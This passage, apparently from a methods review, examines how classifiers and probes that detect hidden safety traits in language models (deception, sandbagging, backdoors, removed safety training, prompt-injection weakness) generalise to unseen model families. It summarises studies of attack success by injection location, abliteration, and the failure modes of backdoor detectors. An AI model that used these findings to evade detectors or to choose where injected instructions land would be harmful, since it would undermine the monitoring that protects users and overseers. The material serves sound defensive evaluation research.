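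Choosing those directions without test labels was harder. The researchers used a language model to pick the directions that seemed to represent deception in general. On a dataset about reporting insider trading, this closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and a probe trained on the test data, but it closed only 25% on a dataset about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. An auditor who moves a probe to a new model family faces this selection problem as well as the problem of alignment.

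Some evidence suggests that a system can use activations from more than one model family to change behaviour. Reese and colleagues describe Tele-LoRA, a network that takes a language model's activations on harmless sentences as input and produces an adapter to make the model safer. Its design accounts for the arbitrary order of neurons. After training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reduced jailbreaks in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-2B-it without further training, although both differ from the first model in number of layers and internal size. This doesn't test prediction, because a system can make a model safer without knowing whether it was unsafe.

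A probe that ranks texts correctly in a new family may still mislabel them. Suppose lies scored above 0.5 and honest answers below 0.5 in the old family, while in the new family lies score between 0.3 and 0.4 and honest answers between 0.1 and 0.2. The AUC in the new family is a perfect 1.0, but a threshold of 0.5 labels every lie as honest. To set a better threshold, the auditor needs some labelled answers from the new model.

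## Testing a classifier on families it has not seen

A proxy classifier's score depends heavily on how the tester divides the models between training and evaluation. Suppose an auditor has labels for 80 models, ten from each of eight families. In families A to D, nine of the ten models have a hidden property, and in families E to H only one does. The auditor trains a classifier on some of these models without realising that it only recognises families. It gives each model the most common label in that model's family. If the training data didn't include the family, it uses the most common label in the most similar training family.

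With a random split, almost every test model has others from its family in the training set. The classifier then scores about 90%, because it misclassifies only the one exception in each family. The table gives its accuracy when the auditor instead holds out each family in turn.

| Held-out family | Models with the property | Most similar known family | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | B | 90% |
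| B | 9 of 10 | A | 90% |
| C | 9 of 10 | E | 10% |
| D | 9 of 10 | A | 90% |
| E | 1 of 10 | C | 10% |
| F | 1 of 10 | B | 10% |
| G | 1 of 10 | E | 90% |
| H | 1 of 10 | C | 10% |

The average is 50%, no better than a coin toss, because similarity between families has nothing to do with the property here.

A later-release split trains on older models and tests on newer ones. Suppose families A to F each released five models before 2026 and five since, while G and H are new. The auditor trains on the 30 older models and tests on the other 50. If half of the exceptions in A to F are among the newer models, the classifier is right about 27 of the 30 successors. It is also right about 10 of the 20 models in G and H, so its overall accuracy is 74%. Without G and H it would have been 90%, so the overall figure depends mostly on how many new developers happened to appear.

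The right split depends on which models the auditor will use the classifier on. A random split is fair if the next model will be another fine-tune of a known base, and a held-out-family split is fair if the next model will have no known relatives. The ecologists Roberts and colleagues (2017) gave similar advice in *Cross-validation Strategies for Data with Temporal, Spatial, Hierarchical, or Phylogenetic Structure*. They found that random splits of data with these structures underestimate error, and warned that holding out whole groups can overestimate it if the data in eventual use are more like the training data than the test data were.

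### Running a held-out-family test

The tester should define the families before looking at the labels. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to move a model to another family after the classifier fails on it. A simple rule is to link any two models that share a base model, developer or teacher model, and to treat each connected group as one family. This can make families too large, because DeepSeek's distilled models would join DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama into a single group. The tester can instead hold out a smaller family and exclude related models outside it from both training and testing. For example, to test on DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, the tester would exclude all other Llama and DeepSeek models from training.

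Relatives include variants that hardly count as separate models, such as compressed copies or the same model run with different system prompts. If the auditor will ask new models new questions, the test should hold out questions too. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) studies how altered prompts affect language models. Its strict test similarly holds out both a whole type of alteration and every variant of the test questions.

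A tester who uses labels to choose the questions, a probe's layer, the threshold or anything else has to use only labels from the training families. Suppose every model in a family has the same label, four of the eight families have the property, and the tester has 1,000 useless features that take a random value for each family. There are 70 ways to pick four families out of eight, so each feature has a 2 in 70 chance of separating the two groups perfectly in one direction or the other. About 29 of the 1,000 will do so. If the tester selects those features using all eight families and only then starts holding families out, the results will be nearly perfect even though the features are unrelated to the property.

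*Many Perturbations* has a milder form of this problem, and acknowledges it. The researchers used earlier analyses to choose the Qwen and Gemma layers and did not repeat the choice inside every fold, so the held-out test is not fully external for those layers.

The remedy is nested cross-validation. With eight families, the tester sets one aside and compares settings by holding out each of the other seven in turn. The tester then retrains on all seven with the best setting, tests once on the family set aside, and repeats the process for each family. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks for AI, uses a nested design but splits the data by model rather than by family. It recomputes the features inside each training fold. It also warns that the errors it reports for the best learning method are optimistic, because it chose that method by its pooled test error.

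With response maps, the tester should also add held-out models one at a time. Helm, Liu and Yang include the test model when they build their map, which is legitimate because the map doesn't use labels. But if a tester adds all ten members of a held-out family at once, some of the map's axes may describe differences within that family, and an auditor with a single new model wouldn't have that information.

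### Tests on unseen developers and base models

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran one of the few published tests that hold out all of a developer's models when predicting a safety trait. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. They put the same malicious text either in a tool's output or in its description, and measured how often the attack succeeded. For some models, the success rate differed greatly between the two locations. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time in tool outputs and 74.6% in tool descriptions, while attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.9% of the time in outputs and 6.8% in descriptions.

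Each method had to predict the location where a model is weaker. The researchers tested 13 models from six providers on four sets of tasks, attacking each model at the location the method picked. A higher attack success rate therefore means a better prediction.

| How the method picked a location | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Always the tool output | 37.5% |
| From results for other providers only | 30.5% |
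| From other results for the same provider | 41.7% |
| From five trial tasks on the model itself, attacking both locations | 44.1% |
| Always the weaker location (known only afterwards) | 46.5% |

Choosing where to attack by learning from other providers worked less well than always attacking the tool output. In the results that Sakib and colleagues publish for each model, all of this loss comes from OpenAI's five models. When those are held out, attacks on the other eight models succeed slightly more often through tool descriptions (38.6%) than through tool outputs (37.0%). The method therefore attacks OpenAI's models through tool descriptions and succeeds 20.1% of the time, when tool outputs would have given 38.2%. For the other five providers it picks tool outputs, as the baseline does. So the average loss of seven points was a loss of 18 points for one provider and none for the rest,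 which is a good reason to report every held-out family separately.

Gemini-3-Flash alone caused the mistake. Without it, the other seven models are clearly weaker in tool outputs, at 41.1% compared with 33.4%, and the method would have chosen correctly for OpenAI.

The 41.7% for same-provider results is also no evidence that other models from the same provider predict a model's weaker location. That method could use the target model's own results on the other sets of tasks. By the same reconstruction, its whole gain over the baseline comes from Gemini-3-Flash, the only Google model in the study. The experiment tests only a simple average over providers, and a classifier that used features of the target model might do better.

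In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) calibrated two backdoor detectors on 34 adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B and then tried them on other base models. One detector measures how unevenly an adapter's weight changes are spread across the network. The other puts various short phrases in front of test inputs and looks for any that change the adapter's answers unusually often.

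The weight detector's AUC was 1.000 on the original base, 0.65 on 23 adapters for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.56 on six adapters for Llama-3.2-1B. The behavioural detector worked on both new bases with its threshold unchanged, possibly because a rate of changed answers means the same thing for any model, while the normal size of a weight change differs between bases. The behavioural test on Llama covered only four adapters. Even on the original base, the behavioural detector missed 13–17% of poisoned adapters when none of its phrases resembled the trigger.

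Other weight statistics did separate the six Llama adapters perfectly, but Lelle found those statistics using the labels of the same six adapters. If three adapters were poisoned and three were clean, a statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all the poisoned ones above the clean ones by chance 1 time in 20. A less even split would make this more likely.

Testing a training procedure on several model families can easily be mistaken for testing a classifier on families it has not seen. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses a separate detector for each of three families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and tests each one on new adapters for the base model it was trained on. The paper presents this as a test of whether its weight signature transfers across architectures, but the design can show only that the training procedure works for each family when labelled adapters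 are available for its base model.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) has a suitable design for testing on unseen families, but it predicts a capability rather than a safety property. It covers 34 models from ten laboratories and uses their scores on a programming test to predict their scores on a science test, leaving out one laboratory at a time. A tester could use the same split when predicting attack success rates.

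### Splitting by release date

There seems to be no published test of a classifier for a hidden safety property on models released later than those it was trained on, but splitting data by date is common in other fields. *AssayBench* (2026), a biology benchmark, takes its training data from experiments published before 2021, its tuning data from 2021 and its test data from later years. An auditor could likewise train a classifier on models released before 2025, tune it on those from 2025 and test it on those from 2026.

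The auditor should train the classifier on the labels as they stood at the cutoff. If someone discovers in 2026 that a model from 2024 has a backdoor, a classifier trained at the end of 2024 couldn't have learned from that discovery. Adding the corrected label to the training set makes the test easier than the auditor's real task.

The time between the cutoff and a model's release probably matters too. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that language models best predict text from around the year of their training data, and that their performance falls faster on later text than on earlier text. That finding concerns text, but a proxy classifier may also become less accurate over time as developers change their training methods. Testers can check this by reporting accuracy separately for models released within six months of the cutoff, within a year, and later. Within each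 group, they should also separate successors from models by new developers, since the invented classifier scored 90% on successors and 50% on models by new developers.

### Why relatives are not independent observations

Biologists face this problem too when they compare many species to test whether two traits evolve together. Joseph Felsenstein's *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985) considers 40 species, 20 descended from each of two distant ancestors. If the two ancestors happened to differ in both traits, the species form two separate clouds on a graph and the traits look strongly correlated, even if they are unrelated within each group. The apparent correlation across all 40 species then comes from a single difference between the two ancestors.

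AI models from one family can inherit a style of answering, a safety property and weaknesses from their shared base model. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar benchmark, selected questions that tricked a panel of models from five companies. The researchers later rescored each company's models on questions chosen without that company's panel member. Scores rose by 0.12 for Meta's models and by 0.07 for DeepSeek's and xAI's, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For Meta and DeepSeek, scores still rose when the researchers left the panel member itself out of the comparison, so a question that tricked one model was more likely to trick its relatives. If a tester chooses a classifier's questions by how some models in a family answer them, the family's other models aren't a fair test of that classifier.

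#### Effective sample size

Linguists have a similar problem with related languages. One solution, in *Computational Typology* (2025), is to treat each language's value as the sum of a part that its whole family shares and a part of its own. A tester can apply the same idea to a classifier's errors. If the shared part has variance $\tau^2$ and the individual part has variance $\sigma^2$, the correlation between two members of a family is

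$$c = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

When $n$ models come in equal families of $k$, each model brings $k-1$ correlated relatives with it. This multiplies the variance of the average error by $1+(k-1)c$, so the models are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)c}$$

independent ones. For 80 models in eight families with $c=0.6$, this is $80/(1+9\times0.6)$, or 12.5. If the classifier is wrong about 10% of models overall, a correlation of 0.6 means that when it is wrong about one model, it is also wrong about a given relative 64% of the time.

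At 90% accuracy, 80 independent models would give a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, but an effective sample size of 12.5 gives 8.5 points. Doubling each family to 20 models raises the effective sample size only from 12.5 to 12.9, and with these eight families it can never exceed $8/0.6$, or 13.3. Doubling the number of families instead would raise it to 25.

An average over all models is less informative when the families differ in size. If one family supplied 73 of the 80 models and seven others supplied one each, the average would be only about as informative as results from two independent models, because it would mostly describe the large family. The tester can avoid this by averaging within each family first and then across families.

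Sakib and colleagues estimated that testing only tool outputs understates a model's worst vulnerability by 9.1 percentage points on average. They measured the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data at random and recalculates the result. Treating the 52 combinations of model and task set as separate observations gave a 95% interval of 4.4 to 14.3 points. Redrawing whole models, which keeps each model's four results together, gave an interval about twice as wide, from 1.6 to 21.1 points. Redrawing whole providers would also account for any similarity between models from the same provider, but six providers are too few for a dependable interval.

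### What a clean record over eight families can prove

A tester may care less about average accuracy than about how often the classifier breaks down on a new family. The tester first has to define a failure, for example missing more than a fifth of the family's models that have the property. If the classifier fails on a share $p$ of all families, the chance that it passes on $F$ independently drawn families is $(1-p)^F$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

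$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/F}$$

| Families tested, with no failures | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

A classifier that fails on nearly a third of all new families would still have a 5% chance of a perfect record on eight, so that rate is the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after a perfect record. One failure among the eight raises the limit to 47%. A tester who wrongly treated the 80 models as independent trials would calculate a limit of 3.7% from a perfect record, about an eighth of the correct figure.

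Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 families, more than most testers could find. Sakib and colleagues had six providers, and Helm, Liu and Yang's list of models has 24. A fine-tuning experiment can produce hundreds of labelled models in about a week, but without adding any developers.

The calculation assumes that the tested families are an independent random sample of the families the auditor will meet. But developers distil one another's models, train on the same public datasets and copy published methods. If ten families were all distilled from one teacher model, the classifier could pass on all ten for the same reason, and the results would provide far less evidence than results from ten independent families. Similarly, *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (2024) points out that picking languages from different language families doesn't guarantee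 that they differ much.

The sample of tested families is rarely random either. Auditors have more labels for popular, well-documented models, but a new model may come from an obscure developer with unusual methods. The limits in the table are therefore probably too optimistic for such a model, and auditors cannot use the tested families to calculate by how much.

### Checks for a classifier that only recognises families

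#### A baseline that knows only the family

The tester can compare the classifier with a rule that predicts from the family alone, like the same-provider baseline in Helm, Liu and Yang's jailbreak study. In the invented data, this rule matches the classifier's 90% on a random split, so the classifier adds nothing. On held-out families, the family label provides no useful information, so any consistent advantage the classifier has over the rule must come from features that carry over between families.

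#### Accuracy within families

When a family includes models with and without the property, the tester can pair each model that has it with a relative that lacks it, and count how often the classifier scores the model with the property higher. This cancels out whatever the two models share through their ancestry. It resembles Felsenstein's solution of comparing differences between related species instead of the species themselves. Guessing scores 50% on this test. The invented classifier also scores 50% if ties count as half, because it gives every member of a family the same score.

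A classifier can fail this check and still find a real pattern between families. *Computational Typology* gives an example in which two features of grammar are correlated across language families, but the data are not enough to tell whether they are also correlated within families. An auditor choosing between two fine-tunes of the same base model needs a correlation that holds within families.

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, studied models that suit this check. The property is whether a model lacks working safety training, either because someone removed it or because the model never had any. Messenger's scanner runs a model on 16 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build a bomb and how to build a birdhouse. It then measures how far apart the two groups lie in the model's activations:

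$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Each $\mu$ is a group's average position along the line between the groups, and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread within a group. A model passes if the separation exceeds 3.5.

Messenger set the threshold on 13 models at a time, tested it on the remaining one, and classified 10 of 14 correctly. A rough 95% interval for that accuracy would run from 45% to 88% even if the models were independent, but they aren't, because nine of the 14 belong to Meta's Llama line. When one Llama model was left out, the other eight were still in the training set.

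Five of the models share Llama-3.1-8B as their base, and four of those lack Meta's safety training or have a weakened version of it. With the threshold at 3.5, the scanner flags three of the four: the untuned base model, Dolphin, which was trained on data without refusals, and an "abliterated" version, made by removing the internal direction linked to refusing. It passes the fourth, DarkIdol, which has a separation of 5.45 but complied with 97% of harmful requests. The only altered Gemma model also passes, at 4.54. The scanner therefore detects some differences between models with the same base, but its success depends on how the safeguards were removed.

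#### Calibration by family

A classifier's probabilities can be right on average but wrong in every family. If it gives every model in two equally large families a 30% chance of having the property, and the true shares are 0% and 60%, its average prediction matches the overall share of 30%. The tester should therefore compare predicted and actual shares separately for each held-out family.

Suppose the invented classifier gives a 90% probability to models that resemble families A to D and 10% to models that resemble E to H. When the auditor holds out each family in turn, 60 models receive 90% and the other 20 receive 10%. Half the models in each group have the property, so the probabilities contain no information about which of these models have it.

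Lelle's weight detector had a related fault. It ranked every poisoned adapter above every clean one at each adapter size tested on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the threshold set on medium-sized adapters missed every poisoned small adapter and flagged every clean large one. Setting a separate threshold for each size could fix this, since an adapter's files state its size. An auditor can't look up the right threshold for a new model family in the same way.

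Small families allow only a crude check. With ten models and a true share of 30%, the observed share has a standard error of 14 percentage points. A tester would notice if the predicted share was 10% and the true share was 90%, but not if the predicted share was 30% and the true share was 40%.

### Planted traits as test material

Researchers can avoid some uncertainty about labels by planting the trait themselves. Labels for natural traits often rely on a model's name or its developer's description, which may be wrong. For example, Messenger at first counted Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 among the models with standard safety training because it is an official instruction-tuned model, but it complied with 95% of harmful requests.

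Planting a property also lets the tester separate it from the model family. If a tester takes ten copies of each of eight base models and plants a backdoor in five copies of each, half of every family has the property, so a baseline that uses only the family scores 50%. The other five copies should receive the same amount of harmless fine-tuning, or the classifier may learn to detect fine-tuning instead of backdoors. With this design, a classifier that succeeds on a held-out base must be detecting some trace of the backdoor that carries over from other bases.

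The tester still has to confirm that the model acquired the trait. When Lelle used the same poisoning procedure on three Llama adapters, the backdoor worked almost every time in two of them but only 30% of the time in the third. All three were trained on poisoned data, but the third is as hard to label as the student model that only partly inherited the French backdoor.

Some traits are too harmful to plant in a test model. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) studies how to detect image-model adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material. The researchers trained adapters only on harmless subjects, and suggest that a safety team could build a detector from permissible stand-ins such as the age of the people depicted. They trained a separate detector for each base model. The labels are certain, but they describe the stand-in, so the tester has to assume that harmful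 adapters differ from ordinary ones in the same way the stand-in adapters do.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether planted safety traits resemble natural ones, and they may not. A researcher usually plants a trait with one recipe, in a short burst of training at the end. A natural weakness, such as poor resistance to jailbreaks, may come from choices made throughout the model's development. A real attacker may also try to hide traces that a researcher would leave visible. A classifier trained on models made with one recipe may therefore have learned to recognise the recipe rather than the trait.

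Even a single named technique can change models' internals differently. Messenger compared an abliterated Llama with an abliterated Gemma from another uploader. The internal direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had a similarity to the original of 0.30 in the Llama and 0.84 in the Gemma, where 1 means identical. Since the models differ in both family and uploader, it's unclear which was responsible. A tester could find out by applying both uploaders' procedures to both base models.

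A useful intermediate test is to try the classifier on backdoors planted by a method absent from its training data, because a classifier that fails on a second artificial backdoor has little chance of detecting a natural one. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) trains a classifier on one backdoor, which unlocks harmful answers, and applies it unchanged to models with other backdoors. TrojAI's cross-round experiment was similar.

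Natural cases are probably best kept for evaluation, with the classifier trained only on planted traits. But most hidden properties have few confirmed natural cases, and the earlier limit applies to them as well. A classifier that caught all five natural backdoors in a test could still miss 45% of natural backdoors overall.

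## Conditions under which the prediction fails

A prediction method that worked on past families may still fail on the next one, because it also relies on an assumption that data from the labelled models can't confirm. Suppose an auditor has examined 40 models and placed them along a single axis according to their answers. All 20 models on the right have a hidden property, and none of the 20 on the left do. A new developer then releases ten models, and five fall on each side, spread out in the same way as the old ones.

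The new models could follow the old pattern, or they could reverse it, with the five on the left having the property and the five on the right lacking it. The auditor has the same evidence in both cases, namely the 40 labelled models and the positions of the ten new ones, so any classifier gives the new models the same labels in both. A classifier that labels $k$ of them correctly in the first case labels $10-k$ correctly in the second, so its average accuracy over the two cases is exactly 50%.

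Neither a better algorithm nor more labelled models from the old families can show whether the link between position and property holds in a new family. The auditor has to assume that it does, usually by assuming that the link is the same in every family. Whether that is reasonable depends on why position and property were linked in the old families. If the property itself shifts a model's answers to the right, the link is unlikely to fail in a new family. If the models on the right merely come from developers with a similar writing style, it could well fail.

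### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what such an assumption has to cover. They call the labelled population the source, $S$, and the new one the target, $T$. For any rule $h$ in the set $H$ of rules that the classifier can choose from, they proved that

$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

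Here $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the rule's error rate on models like the examined ones and $\epsilon_T(h)$ is its error rate on the new family. If the three terms on the right are 5%, 10% and 8%, the rule misclassifies at most 23% of the models in the new family.

The second term measures how much the features of the two populations differ:

$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|P_S[h \neq h'] - P_T[h \neq h']\big|$$

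One measure of the difference between old and new models takes the pair of classification rules whose disagreement rate differs most between the two groups, and reports the size of that gap. If two rules agree on every old model but disagree on half of the new ones, the old labels can't show which rule is better on the new ones.

An auditor can estimate this divergence without labels from the new family by training a second classifier to tell old models from new ones. Strictly, this classifier has to pick out the models on which some two rules in $H$ disagree. If the best such classifier misclassifies 20% of each group, the divergence is $2(1-0.2-0.2) = 1.2$, which adds 0.6 to the bound. If it separates the groups perfectly, the divergence adds 1, and the bound is useless because no error rate exceeds 1. This will probably happen often, since models from different developers are often easy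 to tell apart.

The estimate also needs far more models than auditors have. With $m$ unlabelled models from each population, the bound gains an extra term:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

The bound then holds with probability $1-\delta$, and $v$ measures how flexible the rules are. For straight-line boundaries on a map with two axes, $v$ is 3. At 95% confidence and with 80 models from each side, the extra term is 2.6. Getting it below 0.1 would take about 125,000 models from each side. The bound is therefore too loose to certify a particular family, but it shows which quantities matter.

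#### The term that needs new labels

The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the rule $h^*$ that does best on both populations together:

$$\lambda = \min_{h\in H}\big[\epsilon_S(h)+\epsilon_T(h)\big]$$

The proof shows why it has to be there. Write $\epsilon(h,h^*)$ for the share of models on which two rules disagree. Then

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_T(h^*) + \epsilon_T(h,h^*) \le \epsilon_T(h^*) + \epsilon_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H} \le \lambda + \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}$$

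The first step holds because wherever $h$ is wrong, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree. The second step replaces disagreement on the new family with disagreement on the old models, which adds at most half the divergence. The third step holds because two rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

In the example with ten new models, the rule "models on the right have the property" is perfect in the first world, so $\lambda = 0$. In the second world, the positions are the same but all the new models' labels are reversed. Any rule now gets the new models wrong wherever it gets the old ones right, so its two error rates add up to 1 and $\lambda = 1$. Everything the auditor can measure is identical in the two worlds, so no estimate of $\lambda$ made without labels from the new family can be right in both.

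### What cleverer methods cannot avoid

The bound leaves open whether a better method could succeed when one of its terms is large. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied this question for methods that use labelled old examples and unlabelled new ones. They considered three assumptions: the two populations have similar features, some rule works well on both, and models with the same features are equally likely to have the property in either population (covariate shift).

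Their theorems show that covariate shift cannot make up for the loss of either of the first two assumptions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact statements. If either assumption fails, there are populations where, for any method and any number of models, some labelling gives the method at least a 50% chance of being wrong about at least half of the new population. This rules out a general guarantee, though a particular prediction may still be right.

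An example adapted from the survey has ten examined models at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 on an axis, all without the property, and ten new models at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, all with it. Covariate shift holds because no two models share a position. The two groups have very similar features, since any stretch of the axis contains almost equal numbers of each. The natural rule, that no model has the property, is right about every examined model and wrong about every new one. If the classifier can only predict the property for models below a chosen cut-off, half the divergence is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.9, so the bound correctly allows an error of 100%.

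A common correction is to give more weight to the old models that most resemble the new family. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues found pairs of problems that look identical to the auditor, in which reweighting greatly reduces the error in one and greatly increases it in the other. For example, suppose the old models are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on the feature the classifier uses. Those below 0.7 have the property, those from 0.7 to 0.9 lack it, and those above 0.9 have it. The classifier labels every model below a single cut-off positive. The best cut-off is 0.7, which mislabels about 10% of the old models. All the new models lie above 0.9, so reweighting moves the cut-off to 1 and gives every new model a positive label. If the new models have the property, the error falls from 100% to zero. If they don't, it rises from zero to 100%.

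Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, looked at a case that seems much easier. The auditor knows that the new models all have the same label and that covariate shift holds. Each possible set of features is also at least half as common among the examined models as among the new ones. A direct test of a single new model would settle the question. Without one, as Redko and colleagues state the theorem, the total number of old and new models has to be at least

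$$\sqrt{(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,N}$$

where $N$ is the number of possible sets of features, $\varepsilon$ the tolerated error and $\delta$ the tolerated chance of failure. With $N$ at a million and both tolerances at 10%, that is 775 models. The reason is much like the birthday problem: labels can vary arbitrarily from one set of features to the next, so the auditor has to find an old model that matches a new one exactly.

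The difficulty remains even if nearby models are assumed to share a label. If models with different labels are always at least a ninth of the map's width apart, $10^d$ replaces $N$ on a map with $d$ axes. With the eight axes Helm, Ohata and Priebe used in their audit of political training data, the minimum would be about 7,700 models. These are worst cases, and real labels are probably more orderly.

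#### What helps

Unlabelled models from the new family can still help an auditor choose a cut-off. Suppose models at both ends of an axis have the property and those in the middle lack it, so no single cut-off classifies all three groups correctly. If the auditor sees that the new family occupies only the middle and the right end, they can put the cut-off between those two groups. If they had fixed the classifier before seeing these models, they would have had to guess where to put it.

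Transforming the features to make the old and new families look alike is less dependable. Redko and colleagues describe two 2019 papers, by Zhao and colleagues and by Johansson and colleagues, with examples in which the transformed features match and the error on the old population is low, but predictions on the new population are still poor. A difference in base rates is enough to cause this. If half of the old models have the property and the features match perfectly, a classifier that is right about the old models also flags half of the new ones. If only 10% of the new models have the property, the classifier mislabels at least 40% of the new models.

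Testing a few new models directly helps much more. Redko and colleagues also cite work from 2019 on estimating $\lambda$ once some new labels exist. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues considered training a classifier to minimize a weighted average of its errors on new and old labels, with weight $\alpha$ on the new ones. This average differs from the error on the new family by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}+\lambda)$. If $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}+\lambda$ is 0.6, a weight of 0.75 reduces the maximum difference to 0.15. But training then relies heavily on a few new labels, which increases the sampling error.

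### Features that follow the developer

A feature may have predicted the property in the old families only because the same developers produced both. If the developers who trained hardest against jailbreaks also taught their models to begin every answer with a short summary, a classifier may learn that such summaries indicate a resistant model. A new developer can pick up the format by training on a competitor's answers, without adopting the safeguards. A developer may also deliberately make a model resemble safe ones.

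Response maps may already have this problem, which might explain why Helm, Liu and Yang could predict jailbreak success from harmless prompts alone.

An auditor can check for this problem by having one language model paraphrase every answer into the same plain style before computing the features. If accuracy then drops sharply, the classifier was relying on style. If accuracy holds up, the problem isn't ruled out, because the features may still identify the developer through content, such as how recent the models' knowledge is.

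### Traits acquired after the models branch

Features that come from a shared base model have the same value for every model built on it, so they can't separate two siblings if one acquired the property later, through safety training, a poisoned dataset or a system prompt. If 30% of a base model's fine-tunes have the property, the best rule that uses only the base model's identity labels them all as free of it and is wrong about 30%. Copying the label of one randomly chosen sibling is worse, with an error rate of $2\times0.3\times0.7$, or 42%. Labelling more siblings makes the estimate of the 30% more precise but doesn't bring the error below 30%.

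The clearest sign that the prediction may fail is that labelled siblings differ in the property, as the DeepSeek and Alibaba versions of Qwen2.5-32B do. An auditor with only one labelled sibling can't make this comparison, and has to consider at which stage a developer could have introduced the property. The auditor can reasonably assume that a model inherits a property normally determined by pretraining, but shouldn't assume this for refusal.

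Features computed from the finished model can avoid this failure because the model's answers and final weights reflect every stage of its training. The auditor still has to find a question that reveals the late change, and this may be impossible if the change is a backdoor.

### No labelled model nearby

A nearest-neighbour rule still returns a label when the closest examined model is very far away. Other classifiers can become more confident with distance. A logistic classifier that assigns a probability of 88% to a model one unit from its boundary assigns 99.995% to one five units away, although it may have learned nothing about models that far out.

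Redko and colleagues describe a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour rule that shows the cost of poor coverage. It assumes covariate shift and labels that change gradually across the map. Let $C$ be the smallest ratio, over all regions of the map, between the share of examined models in the region and the share of new models there. The rule then has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$, if the number of labelled models is at least

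$$\left(\frac{4L\sqrt{d}}{C\,\varepsilon\,\delta}\right)^{d+1}$$

where $d$ is the number of axes and $L$ measures how quickly the labels can change. Halving $C$ multiplies the number of labelled models needed by 8 on a map with two axes and by 512 on a map with eight. If some new models lie where there are no examined ones, $C$ is zero and the guarantee disappears, however many labelled models the auditor has elsewhere.

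The failure that is easiest to notice occurs when the new model comes from a different population than the models already examined. The auditor can add the new model to a map of 80 examined models and measure the distance from each of the 81 to its nearest neighbour. If the new model came from the same population, it would have a 1 in 81 chance of being the most isolated. If its distance is several times larger than any other model's, it almost certainly comes from a different population.

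A small distance is less informative. In the example with alternating positions, every new model was one step from an examined model with the opposite label. Two models may also look close only because the auditor's questions or the map's few axes don't capture how they differ.

### A different base rate

A classifier can detect the property equally well in two populations and still give much less reliable warnings in one of them. Suppose it flags 90% of the models with the property (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those without it (its specificity). The table shows its results on two populations of 1,000 models each.

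| | 30% have the property | 3% have the property |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the property | 300 | 30 |
| Correct flags | 270 | 27 |
| False flags | 70 | 97 |
| Chance that a flag is correct | 79% | 22% |
| Chance that a cleared model has the property | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Four in five flags are correct in the first population, but nearly four in five are false in the second, so an auditor who relied on the first figure would be badly misled. A cleared model, however, is more likely to be safe in the second population than in the first.

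An auditor who knows the new base rate can easily correct for the change. The odds that a model has the property are the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't. The auditor multiplies the classifier's odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. Suppose a classifier trained on a balanced set, like the Qwen adapters of Helm, Ohata and Priebe, gives a model a 90% probability of having the property, or odds of 9 to 1. The old base-rate odds are 1, so in a population where 3% have the property, the corrected odds are $9 \times 0.03/0.97$, or 0.28, which is a probability of 22%.

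The auditor can sometimes estimate the new base rate $\pi$ from the share of models that the classifier flags, $q$. With the sensitivity and specificity above, $q = 0.9\pi + 0.1(1-\pi)$, so

$$\pi = \frac{q-0.1}{0.8}$$

A flagged share of 34% implies a base rate of 30%, and a flagged share of 12.4% implies 3%, so a fall in the flagged share suggests that the base rate has fallen. But the base rate estimate is rough, because with 100 new models and a true rate of 3%, its standard error is about four percentage points.

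It also assumes that sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. A flagged share of 34% fits equally well with a base rate of 3% if the classifier now wrongly flags 32% of harmless models. *Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2024) proves a general version of this for a related problem where only positive examples have labels. If the features of both groups can change freely between populations, the unlabelled data don't determine the share of positives.

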